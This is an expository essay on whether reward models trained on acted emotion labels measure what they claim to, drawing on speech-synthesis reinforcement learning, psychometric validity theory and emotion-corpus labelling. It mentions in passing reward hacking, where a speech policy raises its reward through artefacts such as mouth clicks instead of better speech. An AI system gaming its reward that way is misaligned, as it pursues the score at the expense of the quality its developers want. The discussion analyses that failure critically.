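# Construct Validity of Reward Models Trained on Acted or Artificial Labels

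## Reward models, construct validity and acted labels

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs, and developers train another model, the policy, to increase that score. Reward models are best known from chatbot training, where they stand in for human judges. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as proxies for human preferences. A reward model learns what to score from labels. In emotion recognition, many of those labels are acted, meaning that a researcher told someone to display an emotion and the label records that instruction rather than how the person felt. In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a quality that can't be observed directly, such as anger or helpfulness. It matters in practice for reward models because training pushes the policy towards whatever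 the score actually measures.

*Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability* (Liu, Sisman and Li, 2021) is an early case from speech synthesis. Liu, Sisman and Li wanted a system whose happy sentences would sound recognisably happy. They first trained an emotion recogniser, a classifier that takes in a recording and outputs a probability distribution over five labels (happy, angry, neutral, sad and surprise). They then had the speech system generate utterances. The reward was the share of every 20 utterances for which the recogniser gave the target emotion a probability above 0.5. If 13 of the 20 qualified, the reward was 0.65.

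The recogniser had learned "happy" from ESD, a database that Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe in *Emotional Voice Conversion*. Its speakers read the same 350 sentences in each of five emotions, on request, and were told to leave out laughter and sighs. Liu and colleagues used the ten English speakers. The reward therefore taught the system to produce sounds that resemble, in whatever respects the recogniser picks up, how ten people sounded when asked to read a sentence happily. Pitch is an obvious candidate, because the men's average rose from 108 Hz in neutral readings to 143 Hz in happy ones, and the women's from 149 to 207 Hz. The result may not be happy speech by any standard outside the recording room, although fifteen listeners preferred the system's emotional expression to that of two rivals, which is some evidence that it is.

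The idea has lasted. *HPRO* (2026) traces a line from this system to current reinforcement-learning methods that still use emotion-based rewards.

### How a label becomes a reward

Training a recogniser is ordinary classification. For each labelled recording, the classifier outputs a probability for every emotion, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss $-\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{recording})$. If the classifier gives a clip labelled "happy" a probability of 0.60 for happy, the loss is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If training raises that probability to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11.

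Turning this into a reward takes almost no further work. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, drop the threshold and use the log-probability itself:

$$R = \log P(\text{target emotion} \mid \text{output})$$

A synthetic clip scored at 0.60 now receives a reward of −0.51, and one at 0.90 receives −0.11. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) describes the same reward summed over several classifiers, with emotion as one of the tasks. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as the negative of the recogniser's loss. The recogniser is first trained on fixed recordings to reduce this loss, then held fixed while the policy learns to generate speech that reduces it. Policy training therefore adds no new information about happiness.

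Reward models for chatbots usually have no category to predict. Annotators see two outputs and choose the better one, and the records of such choices are preference data. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the choices into scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives the two outputs, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts a preference for A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. If annotators pick A in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.10. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so the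 scale has no natural zero. The scores encode only how often people in the annotators' position choose one output over another, and reading them as "helpfulness" is an interpretation.

Policy training looks much the same with either kind of reward. A common objective, which Gao and colleagues also give, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started as. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. Suppose the starting model produces two readings of a sentence equally often, and the recogniser rates them 0.60 and 0.90 for happy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reading's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. With β at 1, the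 higher-scoring reading goes from 50 to 60 percent of outputs. With β at 0.1, the value in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it goes to 98 percent. A moderate difference in the recogniser's output becomes a near-certainty in the policy's behaviour, whatever caused the difference. It may have been a brighter tone of voice, or it may have been reward hacking, a rise in the score by means that do not improve the speech, such as the mouth clicks that Wang and colleagues observed.

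### Construct validity

Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take generated content and return a score for how good it is. In that sense, a reward model is a measuring instrument, and psychologists have argued for seventy years about how to tell what an instrument measures.

That argument starts from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows in test performance. Cronbach and Meehl held that testers must investigate construct validity whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure. Their example is an invented Test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify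 using X to predict sweating, but not to measure proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. They then imagine that X also correlates .68 with an existing anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to maintain. The anxiety interpretation gains support because it fits a web of expected relations, which they called a nomological network.

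One of their remarks about coaching also applies to reward models. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If coaching raises only the score, the test was a poor measure. Training a policy against a reward model is a very intensive form of coaching, so we can ask whether it improves the quality the reward model is meant to measure or only raises the reward.

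The history of the thermometer provides the best argument against dismissing acted labels outright. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch. A recogniser trained on acted labels could likewise become more reliable than those labels. But people came to trust thermometers over touch because thermometers revealed regularities they had never detected by touch, such as steady melting points, and a recogniser would need a comparable record.

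Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself. The same recogniser score may therefore support the interpretation "this clip resembles acted happiness" but not "this caller is happy". Messick also allowed scores to describe objects, including the quality of artistic products, where Cronbach and Meehl had spoken of people. Without that extension, applying construct validity to synthetic speech would be a stretch.

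Messick named two ways a score can go wrong, and ESD can illustrate both. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the quality it is meant to capture, as when a recogniser has learned happiness only from clips without laughter. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than that quality affects the score. The English-speaking women in ESD averaged 149 Hz when neutral and the men 143 Hz when happy, so a happiness score that relied on raw pitch would tend to place neutral women above happy men.

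### Reliability and the kinds of evidence

High accuracy figures are common in emotion recognition, but they may reflect reliability rather than validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible. A result can fall anywhere on the continuum between the two.

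Liu and colleagues' recogniser classified 90.4 percent of its test clips correctly. The test clips came from the same speakers as the training clips, under the same instructions, so the figure is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity. A result from Gao and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their policy raised the share of English "happy" clips that a classifier accepted as happy from 0.80 to 0.92, but the classifier was emotion2vec-plus-large, which had also produced the emotion labels for training the reward model. The system also learned to add laughter and audible breaths. Listeners may well have found these convincing, but the classifier's acceptance rate cannot show whether they did.

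Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. An anger recogniser would have it if its scores rose and fell with, say, speakers' own reports of anger and the judgements of people who read only the transcript. Discriminant evidence is the absence of agreement where the construct predicts none. A "happy" score should stay low for surprised and angry speech, even though ESD's speakers raised their pitch for all three. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed on this point. In one 1934 data set, schoolchildren's ratings of each other mostly reflected the rating method. Their ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, and only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

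Predictive evidence is a correlation with a criterion that the investigator obtains later. If anger scores from the first minute of a support call predict which callers file a complaint that week, the scores have some predictive validity, and a company that cares only about complaints might not seek other evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the same categories to AI evaluation, where construct validity has received little attention.

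Measurement invariance means that a score has the same meaning in different groups or conditions. A happiness score of 0.8, for example, would have to indicate the same degree of happiness in a Mandarin speaker as in an English speaker. *GYROval* (2026) reports that cross-cultural researchers disagree about how strict this requirement should be. It also describes a failure of invariance outside emotion research, in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. In people, scores on items where agreement indicates more of a trait correlate negatively (−.69 to −.82) with scores on items where agreement indicates less. In the models, the correlations were positive (.61 to .81), which suggests that their answers reflected a habit of responding rather than an underlying trait. An emotion reward faces a similar shift, because any evidence supporting the recogniser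 comes from human voices, while policy training applies the recogniser to synthetic ones.

### Portrayed, felt and perceived emotion

The label "happy" on a recording can refer to three things. The portrayed emotion is the one the speaker was told to show, the felt emotion is the one the speaker experiences, and the perceived emotion is the one observers attribute to the speaker. For example, a bored actor who is told to sound happy can sound surprised to listeners. An acted label records only the portrayed emotion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch in ESD between what speakers intended and what listeners heard, and leave it for later work.

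Which of the three matters depends on the use. A speech synthesiser's target is perceived emotion, because it needs to sound right to listeners, and acted labels are at least a plausible approximation of that. For a system meant to detect distress in a patient or caller, the target is felt emotion, and acted labels are a much worse approximation. The research literature does not separate these uses. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a review of speech emotion recognition, lists studies that give companion bots or call screening among their motivations and use corpora such as IEMOCAP, EMO-DB and SAVEE, which all consist wholly or partly of acted speech.

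Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, address the corresponding confusion in research on faces by separating three kinds of question. Production concerns how people's faces move when they feel something. Perceptual accuracy concerns whether observers' interpretations match what the person feels. Perceiver response concerns only how observers interpret a face, regardless of what the person feels. A posed photograph has no felt emotion to compare with the expression or with observers' interpretations. It can therefore support a claim such as "most people call this face angry", but not "people can tell when someone is angry" or "this is what angry people look like". Dawel and colleagues would rename many published measures of recognition accuracy as measures of consensus. They add that consensus is a low standard, since people also agree on what emoticons express.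 The argument depends on how the picture was produced, so it also applies to voices.

A test of perceptual accuracy needs some fact about the person in the picture to check judgments against. In a 1978 experiment that Dawel and colleagues describe, LaRusso asked observers to judge whether someone was expecting an electric shock. People with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than the comparison group with posed expressions but better with spontaneous ones, so using only posed expressions would have led to the opposite conclusion.

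Facts of this kind are hard to get, because people's reports of their own feelings are often biased and the same film clip can frighten one viewer and bore another. Felt emotion is thus a clear example of what Cronbach and Meehl described, a quality for which every available criterion is imperfect.

Defenders of posed faces reply that a careful pose reproduces the muscle movements of a real expression, so observers' responses to it should carry over to everyday life. Dawel and colleagues tested part of this by having 16 people rate how genuine or fake the expression looked in each photograph from the four most widely used databases. On average across the databases, 68 percent of the anger photographs and 72 percent of the disgust photographs were rated on the fake side of the scale, compared with 7 percent of the happy ones. Posed faces may therefore be a doubtful guide even to how people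 respond to real expressions, at least for negative emotions.

### From elicitation to optimised output

Liu and colleagues' system includes every stage from elicitation to optimised speech. Someone asks a speaker to read a sentence happily, and the recording is labelled "happy" whether or not the speaker was. A classifier learns which sounds go with the label. The reward is based on the classifier's output, and the speech is optimised to increase it. Each stage builds on the one before without correcting it, so any initial mismatch between portrayed and felt emotion remains at the end, along with the classifier's own errors. Preference data passes through a similar chain, in which a paid annotator compares two answers to a question that somebody else asked, and the annotator's choice becomes the label.

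## How emotion labels are produced

An emotion label may come from a researcher who chose it before the recording began, from the speaker, or from a student who listened to the clip years later. Depending on the procedure, the label records portrayed, felt or perceived emotion.

### Posing

In the psychologist Paul Ekman's Directed Facial Action Task, an experimenter tells the poser how to arrange the face, one part at a time, without mentioning any emotion. For disgust, as Dawel and colleagues recount, the poser has to wrinkle the nose, part the lips, pull the lower lip down and let the tongue come forward a little. The researcher then labels the photograph "disgust" because Ekman had derived that arrangement from studies of real expressions. The poser may feel nothing and may not know which emotion the face should show. Any portrayal is therefore the researcher's, and the label is only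 as good as the theory behind the instructions.

The photographs in Ekman and his colleagues' sets and in the Radboud Faces Database come from the task, except for the happy faces in Ekman's *Pictures of Facial Affect*, which the photographer caught during spontaneous interaction. This exception does not seem to explain why raters find the happy faces in the standard databases so much more genuine than the angry ones. The Radboud models posed their smiles, and only 5 percent of those smiles had an average rating on the fake side.

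Other researchers simply name the emotion, as was done for the Karolinska and NimStim face databases and many speech corpora. Cao, Cooper and colleagues, in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, describe 7,442 clips in which 91 actors speak 12 sentences in an angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad or neutral way, at several levels of intensity. RAVDESS is even more uniform. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* describes 24 actors saying "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in eight emotional tones. They say each sentence twice at each of two intensities (neutral has only one), for a total of 60 clips per actor.

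In both corpora the researcher fixes the label before the actor speaks, so it records portrayed emotion. CREMA-D also includes judgments from 2,443 other people. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that they recognised the intended emotion 40.9 percent of the time from audio alone. Guessing among six emotions would give about 17 percent, so the actors did convey some of the intended emotion, but more than half of these judgments contradicted the instruction. Training a classifier on the instructions would therefore teach it something noticeably different from training it on the listeners' choices, even though the six labels have the same names.

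*The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking* describes the listeners' task as recognising the emotion the actor intended, so even their choices aren't quite reports of perceived emotion. A listener may well hear an unconvincing tremble, conclude that the actor is trying to sound afraid, and answer "fear".

### Acting a scene

Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008), in *IEMOCAP*, gave actors scenes to play to get more convincing performances. Seven professionals and three drama students, working in five pairs, rehearsed three short plays under a director who watched for exaggeration. They also improvised around eight situations. In one, an airline has lost a passenger's bag, which cost over $150, and will pay only $50. In this scenario the passenger is furious and the airline employee tries to calm things down, but the actors choose their own words.

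Busso and colleagues did not use the target emotion as the label, because an actor may miss the target and viewers may interpret the same performance differently. Three students watched each conversation in order and assigned every turn to one of nine categories or wrote in their own. The most frequent choice became the label. Although the speech in IEMOCAP is acted, its labels therefore record the emotion viewers perceived rather than the one the actor was meant to portray.

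When emotions blend, the procedure can leave even a clearly happy line without a label. In one improvised scene, a woman tells a friend that she is getting married. Three viewers labeled the line where she says, laughing, that he proposed and she accepted. One chose "excited", another chose "happy", and the third chose both, so each category got two votes. Busso and colleagues assign a label only when a single category has the most votes, so this line doesn't get one.

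The viewers' votes produced a single winning label for 74.6 percent of turns. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.27 for the whole corpus. It rose to 0.35 when Busso and colleagues merged "happy" with "excited" and grouped the rarer emotions together, so some of the disagreement was between labels with similar meanings.

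Six of the actors also labelled their own improvised turns. Their choices matched the viewers' majority label 60 percent of the time on average, and for one actress only 44 percent. The viewers matched it 79 percent of the time, though that figure is inflated because their own votes determined the majority. It isn't clear whether an actor who labels her own performance is reporting what she felt, what she meant to show or what she sees on the screen.

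### Inducing an emotion

Researchers can show people film clips and record their faces without telling them what expression to make. *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reviews several databases that contain both kinds of expression. For one of them, SASE-FE, 50 people posed six expressions and also watched clips that psychologists had chosen to provoke genuine versions of them. If researchers label a recording with the emotion they expected the clip to provoke, the label is only a guess at felt emotion. It is better to ask viewers what they felt. In the small SPOS corpus, two annotators labelled expressions according to what the seven participants reported feeling. Of the procedures described here, this one comes closest to labelling felt emotion, even with the usual reservations about self-report.

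Unlike a film, a Wizard-of-Oz study gives participants something to be annoyed with. They believe they are dealing with a machine, while a hidden person operates it. *Releasing a thoroughly annotated and processed spontaneous emotional database* (Batliner, Steidl and Nöth, 2008) describes FAU Aibo, a corpus of 51 German children aged 10 to 13 talking to Sony's robot dog. The researchers told the children to talk to the robot as they would to a friend. The children thought it was obeying them, if rather slowly, but an operator ran it through a fixed sequence of actions, some of them disobedient, whatever the child said. It was difficult to provoke the children without making them give up.

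Five linguistics students then labelled every word as neutral or as one of ten other categories, which the researchers had chosen after looking through the data. A word received a label if at least three students agreed on it, so the labels again record perceived emotion. Of 48,401 words, 39,169 were labelled neutral, 101 joyful and 84 angry. Another 1,260 were labelled "motherese", the tone adults use with babies, and 2,528 were labelled emphatic, which Batliner and colleagues treat as a possible early sign of trouble in the conversation.

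Because 84 words are too few to train on, Batliner and colleagues merged "angry", "touchy" and "reprimanding" into one class of 1,557 words, which they named "Angry". A word could be included with two votes for touchy and one for reprimanding. Only 619 words had a majority for any one of the three original labels, so the students had not agreed on which of the three applied to most words in the new class. At most one word in eighteen has a majority for "angry" itself. Batliner and colleagues explain this openly, but someone who reads only the class name would badly overestimate how much anger the data contains.

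### Labelling found recordings

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) uses podcasts that were already online instead of laboratory recordings, so nobody gave the speakers instructions. The corpus holds 409 hours of speech from 6,007 podcasts. Software cut the podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds and discarded those with music, noise or more than one speaker. At least five raters then chose a main emotion for each turn from eight options or supplied another, and rated how positive, active and dominant the speaker sounded. The most frequent main emotion became the label. The speakers did not label their own emotions, so these labels also describe perceived emotion.

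Millions of turns survived the software's filters, and most were probably neutral. Busso and colleagues therefore ranked the turns with existing emotion recognisers and sent those that seemed emotional to the raters. As a result, only 28 percent of the labelled clips are neutral. But the recognisers' training data included CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, so the selection of unscripted speech depended partly on acted speech. Busso and colleagues knew of this risk and spread the selection over more than 48 criteria, some of which used only the transcript. This protects the corpus against the biases of a single recogniser, but less well against biases that many recognisers share. A speaker whose anger no model detected would have had little chance of being heard by a rater.

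Around September 2021, the team noticed that workers on its crowdsourcing platform, some of them probably bots, were returning batches with every clip marked "happy". It eventually removed 430 workers and their 44,968 annotations, and hired students from the University of Texas at Dallas. The students received a weekly report on how well they agreed with one another. Those below the threshold had to relabel clips on which they had disagreed with the others, and then saw the others' answers. Agreement on the main emotion rose to a kappa of 0.411. Kappa would rise whether this retraining taught students to hear emotion more accurately or only to predict one another's answers.

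### Imitating a face

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, returned to posed expressions but had participants, rather than experimenters, choose the labels. They gathered 4,659 photographs of facial expressions from existing datasets, online searches and people's reactions to emotional films, and recruited 5,833 participants in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. For each photograph they saw, participants took a webcam picture of themselves imitating the expression, and were told to imitate it well enough that others would rate it like the original. On the same page, they chose from 48 terms for emotions and mental states those that matched what the person in the photograph seemed to be feeling, and rated the strength of each up to 100. This produced 423,193 imitations.

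Participants posed all of these faces on request, but the request named no emotion, and no researcher had decided in advance that a given photograph showed anger or doubt. The participant who imitated the expression supplied the label through ratings, and could give one face several emotions at different strengths. Ekman's task also leaves the emotion unnamed, but the experimenter supplies the label from theory.

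Brooks and colleagues interpret the ratings as the emotions that the person in the picture believes others will perceive. This is close to perceived emotion, with the poser as the first perceiver. The weakness is that one rating serves both as a judgment of the original photograph and as a self-report about the imitation. If someone tries to copy a subtle look of doubt but ends up looking sleepy, the imitation is still labeled as doubt. To guard against this, another 7,957 people rated the imitations without seeing the originals.

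Because the expressions were posed, Brooks and colleagues could randomly assign people to imitate each photograph. The age, sex and lighting in the imitations therefore bear no relation to those in the original. A neural network predicting the original's average ratings from the imitations alone can't rely on these cues and has to use facial movement. Brooks and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure felt emotion.

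### Keeping the clips on which raters agree

Once several people have labelled a clip, it is natural to keep only the clips on which they agree, since the other labels look unreliable. But raters agree most readily on prototypical expressions, those that follow the standard pattern for an emotion, so the filter also changes what is in the corpus. Suppose that 20 percent of clips are prototypical and that each of five raters independently picks the intended label for these with probability 0.9. For all other clips the probability is 0.5. The chance that at least four of the five pick the intended label is

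$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

which is 0.92 for a prototypical clip and 0.19 for any other. Of 1,000 clips, the filter keeps about 184 of the 200 prototypical ones and 150 of the remaining 800. The prototypical share has gone from 20 percent to 55 percent. If all five raters have to agree, it reaches 83 percent, and six clips in seven are gone.

Discarding clips on which raters disagree makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but narrows the range of expression. Even with better raters and recordings taken entirely from ordinary life, a classifier trained on the remaining clips will have seen few ambiguous ones. Batliner and colleagues treat words in the Aibo corpus with four or five matching votes as "some sort of prototypes". They also remark that, in their experience, a convenient choice of subsample often improves a classifier's results more than the choice of classifier does.

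Researchers who record actors often filter their samples much more heavily. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected that an influential 1996 study by Banse and Scherer had attempted to classify only 16.9 percent of the vocal samples its actors recorded. Scherer and Tanja Bänziger replied that the selection is deliberate, because studying a code that people share has to start from examples they can read. That is a fair answer for a study of the code, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how people usually sound.

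### For and against actors

In *On the use of actor portrayals in research on emotional expression*, Scherer and Bänziger defend the use of actors, beginning with how seldom strong emotions occur. When researchers asked a roughly representative sample of Swiss people for the most important emotion they had felt the day before, anger and joy were the only emotions named by more than a tenth. Sadness and fear were each named by 2 or 3 percent. A researcher hoping to record strong emotions as they occur could wait a long time, and would usually need permission to record, which puts people on their guard. Inducing them in a laboratory doesn't solve the problem, because ethics committees won't allow anything that would really frighten or enrage a participant, and the mild states researchers can induce show little on the face.

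Their more original argument is that little expression is unregulated anyway. They distinguish push factors, such as bodily arousal, which drive expression from within, from pull factors, the norms and intentions that shape it into a pattern other people will understand. At the end of a beauty pageant, the loser is probably disappointed but has to look delighted for the winner, and the winner has to add tears and disbelief to her happiness. Most everyday expression is regulated to some extent in this way. An actor's portrayal therefore differs from it in degree, and has the advantage that the researcher knows what the actor was trying to do, which nobody knows about a stranger on a podcast.

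Acting also gives researchers control. The same person can express ten emotions in the same words, several times, in front of a good camera, so researchers can attribute differences between the recordings to the emotion. Scherer and Bänziger want professional actors, a director, and methods that have the actor recall or imagine the emotion. The speakers in ESD read sentences aloud on request, which gave them little opportunity to recall or imagine an emotion.

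Critics accept much of this but object to how the recordings are used. In *Desperately Seeking Emotions*, Batliner, Fischer and colleagues start from a call centre whose automatic system must detect when a caller is getting angry and bring in a human operator. They argue that staged anger is too stereotyped and exaggerated to prepare a system for that task. Douglas-Cowie and colleagues found that most of the emotional databases they reviewed consisted of simulated emotions, often in isolated sentences. Critics point out that such material loses the mixed feelings and conversational context of real life. In the Aibo paper, Batliner and colleagues accept that acted data may be adequate for basic research, but insist that a classifier for use outside the laboratory needs training data as close as possible to the data it will process there.

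On this view, the rarity of strong emotion is part of the classifier's task. If four words in five are neutral and almost none are angry, a system trained on equal amounts of six vivid emotions has learned the wrong proportions as well as the wrong sounds. The fact that people regulate their emotions in everyday life does not make acted expressions a substitute for everyday ones. Dawel and colleagues count polite smiles and masked feelings among the naturalistic expressions they want researchers to record. They add that researchers can now use statistical models to separate out much of the variation they once had to remove by standardising the pictures, although posed faces are still useful where an experiment needs tight control.

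Acting and realism may be partly compatible. In their IEMOCAP paper, Busso and colleagues argue that good acted databases are possible if experienced actors talk to each other instead of reciting alone. They also had viewers label the recordings, so a recording isn't mislabeled just because an actor failed to convey the intended emotion, although the emotions are still acted.

Scherer and Bänziger say explicitly that portrayals can't be treated as spontaneous expressions, and that their use is limited to the shared code. Yet they also recommend portrayals as a standard for evaluating both synthetic expression and automatic detection. This follows from their argument in the case of synthetic expression, since a synthetic voice has to use a code that listeners understand. It is harder to justify for detection. A furious caller who keeps their voice level is also under a strong pull, but towards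 sounding calm, and an actor told to be recognisably angry won't produce this kind of controlled speech.

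## How acted expressions differ from spontaneous ones

Researchers usually ask actors for strong emotions, give them neutral sentences to say, and record them in a silent room. Most recordings of everyday speech are milder and noisier. Acted speech could therefore sound different from spontaneous speech even if acting itself had no effect. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) tried to separate these influences in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, the largest comparison of acted and spontaneous speech.

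### Voices

Juslin and colleagues collected 1,877 single-sentence clips, 643 posed and 1,234 spontaneous, from 23 datasets in five European languages. The spontaneous clips came from sources such as talk shows, political debates, computer games and people trying to complete an impossible Lego task. Three speech researchers and three students rated every clip. On a scale from 0 to 4, posed clips averaged 1.58 for emotional intensity and spontaneous clips 1.28, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen posed clip would be more intense than a randomly chosen spontaneous one about 61 percent of the time. Posed clips in the existing datasets are therefore more intense on average, as critics usually complain, but the two kinds overlap a lot.

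Juslin and colleagues expected posed and spontaneous clips to sound equally genuine once matched for intensity. They discarded clips with bad sound or almost no emotion, then randomly drew 60 spontaneous and 57 posed clips spread over low, medium and high intensity. Thirty-two students rated how genuine the emotion sounded on a scale from 0 to 4. Contrary to the prediction, spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed clips 2.66. A rating of 2 meant a mixture of genuine and deliberate emotion, so on average listeners did not judge the posed clips to be entirely fake.

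Overacting does not seem to have given the actors away, because listeners found high-intensity clips slightly more genuine than the others. The words and the recording quality do not seem to have given them away either. Across the 117 clips, ratings of genuineness had almost no correlation with verbal cues (.09) or sound quality (−.06). Both could have helped listeners, because the spontaneous speakers' words revealed more about their feelings at medium and high intensity, and their recordings were worse at high intensity, which could suggest real life.

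Listeners may be unable to tell acted speech from spontaneous speech even when the two differ on average. According to Juslin and colleagues, earlier studies disagreed about whether listeners can tell them apart. Audibert and colleagues (2008) played posed and spontaneous clips in pairs, and 78 percent of their participants did better than chance. Listeners could not tell acted from authentic speech in studies by Scheiner and Fischer (2011), who used professional actors, and Jürgens and colleagues (2015), who used untrained speakers. Comparing two clips is probably easier than judging one alone, and some of the samples were small.

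If listeners can hear a difference between acted and spontaneous expressions, the recordings should differ acoustically. Juslin and colleagues looked for cases where an emotion changes the voice in one way when people act and in another when they don't. They did not consider a general difference in level, such as higher pitch in all posed clips, strong evidence, because groups of speakers often differ in this way. They measured 13 features, including pitch range, speech rate and the length of pauses, in 428 clips of anger, fear, happiness and sadness. They analyzed low and medium intensity separately and left out high-intensity clips because there were too few.

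Eight of the 26 tests for a difference in pattern were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. At low intensity, spontaneous angry speech was faster than posed angry speech, and posed happy speech varied more in pitch. At medium intensity, posed anger had more jitter (irregularity in the timing of the vocal folds' vibrations). These effects are moderate. A random spontaneous angry clip would be faster than a random posed one about 70 percent of the time. For most features, the emotions affected posed and spontaneous speech in similar ways.

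This similarity may be overstated. Some groups were so small that real differences could have gone unnoticed. Spontaneous fear, for example, had only 11 clips. The posed clips were also labeled by the emotion portrayed, while many of the spontaneous clips were labeled by the emotion observers perceived, so those spontaneous clips would leave out anger that was too controlled or unusual for observers to notice.

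In their last study, Juslin and colleagues tested the claim that voices convey distinct emotions only when people act. Seventeen listeners heard the 60 spontaneous clips and chose among eight emotions and "other". The most popular answer received 72 percent of the votes for high-intensity clips, 58 percent for medium and 46 percent for low. Random answers would have given it about 24 percent, so listeners agreed well above chance even on the low-intensity clips. Fleiss' kappa fell from .43 at high intensity to .17 at low intensity. The 72 percent is at least similar to typical accuracy for posed speech, but it measures only agreement, because for many clips nobody knew what the speaker felt. It also reflects a narrow range of emotions, since anger and sadness made up 69 percent of the answers for high-intensity clips.

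### Experienced actors

Krahmer and Swerts, in *On the Role of Acting Skills*, expected better actors to solve the problem. They used a mood-induction technique in which people read 40 sentences, progressing from neutral ones to ones such as "God I feel great!" Some participants read positive or negative sentences and tried to feel what they said. Others acted against the text, reading gloomy sentences joyfully or joyful ones gloomily. This second group included 20 actors with an average of 11 years' experience and 20 people with no acting experience. Forty judges then watched each speaker's final sentence without sound and rated the speaker's emotional state from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

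| Speakers | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | 4.69 | 3.29 |
| Acting, no experience | 4.70 | 2.89 |
| Acting, experienced | 5.71 | 2.40 |

People who read neutral sentences scored 3.56. Experienced actors scored almost twice as far from neutral as non-acting speakers when expressing positive emotion, and about four times as far when expressing negative emotion. Untrained people who acted joy were indistinguishable from people who were not acting. Wilting, Krahmer and Swerts (2006) had earlier found that posed expressions were more stereotypical and stronger than non-posed ones. Krahmer and Swerts cite a follow-up in which Czech judges, who did not understand the Dutch sentences, perceived acted emotion as stronger when they only heard the speakers, although the difference was smaller than in the silent videos.

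The experiment may exaggerate the effect of experience. An actor who has to sound joyful while reading about despair has a reason to overdo it, and these actors had no director and no scene to play. But the experiment does show that intensity can result from the instruction. Juslin and colleagues matched clips for intensity, which is right for isolating the effect of acting but removes one of the ways acted recordings usually differ from ordinary ones.

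Portrayed and felt emotion can overlap. Actors who had portrayed joy reported feeling better afterwards than those who had portrayed gloom (5.32 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale). This difference was about midway between those for the non-acting speakers and the untrained ones.

### Faces

One reason to expect posed and spontaneous faces to differ is that the brain controls voluntary and involuntary facial movements through separate pathways. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with brain damage who can smile on request but do not smile at something pleasant, and others with the opposite problem. In healthy people the pathways usually work together, which is one reason purely spontaneous expressions are rare.

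*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest comparison. The researchers analysed 3,812 videos, 1,624 of them posed, with software that estimates which facial muscles are moving. They then scored how closely each face matched the prototypical expression for its label, such as raised cheeks and upturned lip corners for happiness. Posed faces averaged 51 and spontaneous ones 34, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The software correctly classified 70 percent of posed faces and 45 percent of spontaneous ones.

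In a smaller study, 124 people watched videos from a sample of 162. They recognised posed expressions more easily than spontaneous ones, by 0.91 standard deviations. On seven-point scales, they rated the posed expressions as more intense (4.5 against 3.7) but less natural (3.7 against 4.9).

Krumhuber and colleagues did not match the posed and spontaneous videos for intensity. The spontaneous videos were longer and had smaller faces and more head movement. The average video lasted 99 seconds in one spontaneous database and 0.7 seconds in one posed database, although the researchers shortened long videos for the human viewers.

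The labels in the spontaneous databases may also be wrong, because these databases relied on films and tasks meant to induce a particular emotion. If someone laughs at a film meant to disgust and the label stays "disgust", the face will count as unprototypical and hard to recognise. Some of the apparent ambiguity of spontaneous faces may therefore come from mislabelling.

Posed expressions are not always easier to read than spontaneous ones. Talipski, Palermo and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)*, cite a recent study by Cong and colleagues in which people were better at labelling negative expressions when they were posed, but better at labelling positive expressions when they were spontaneous.

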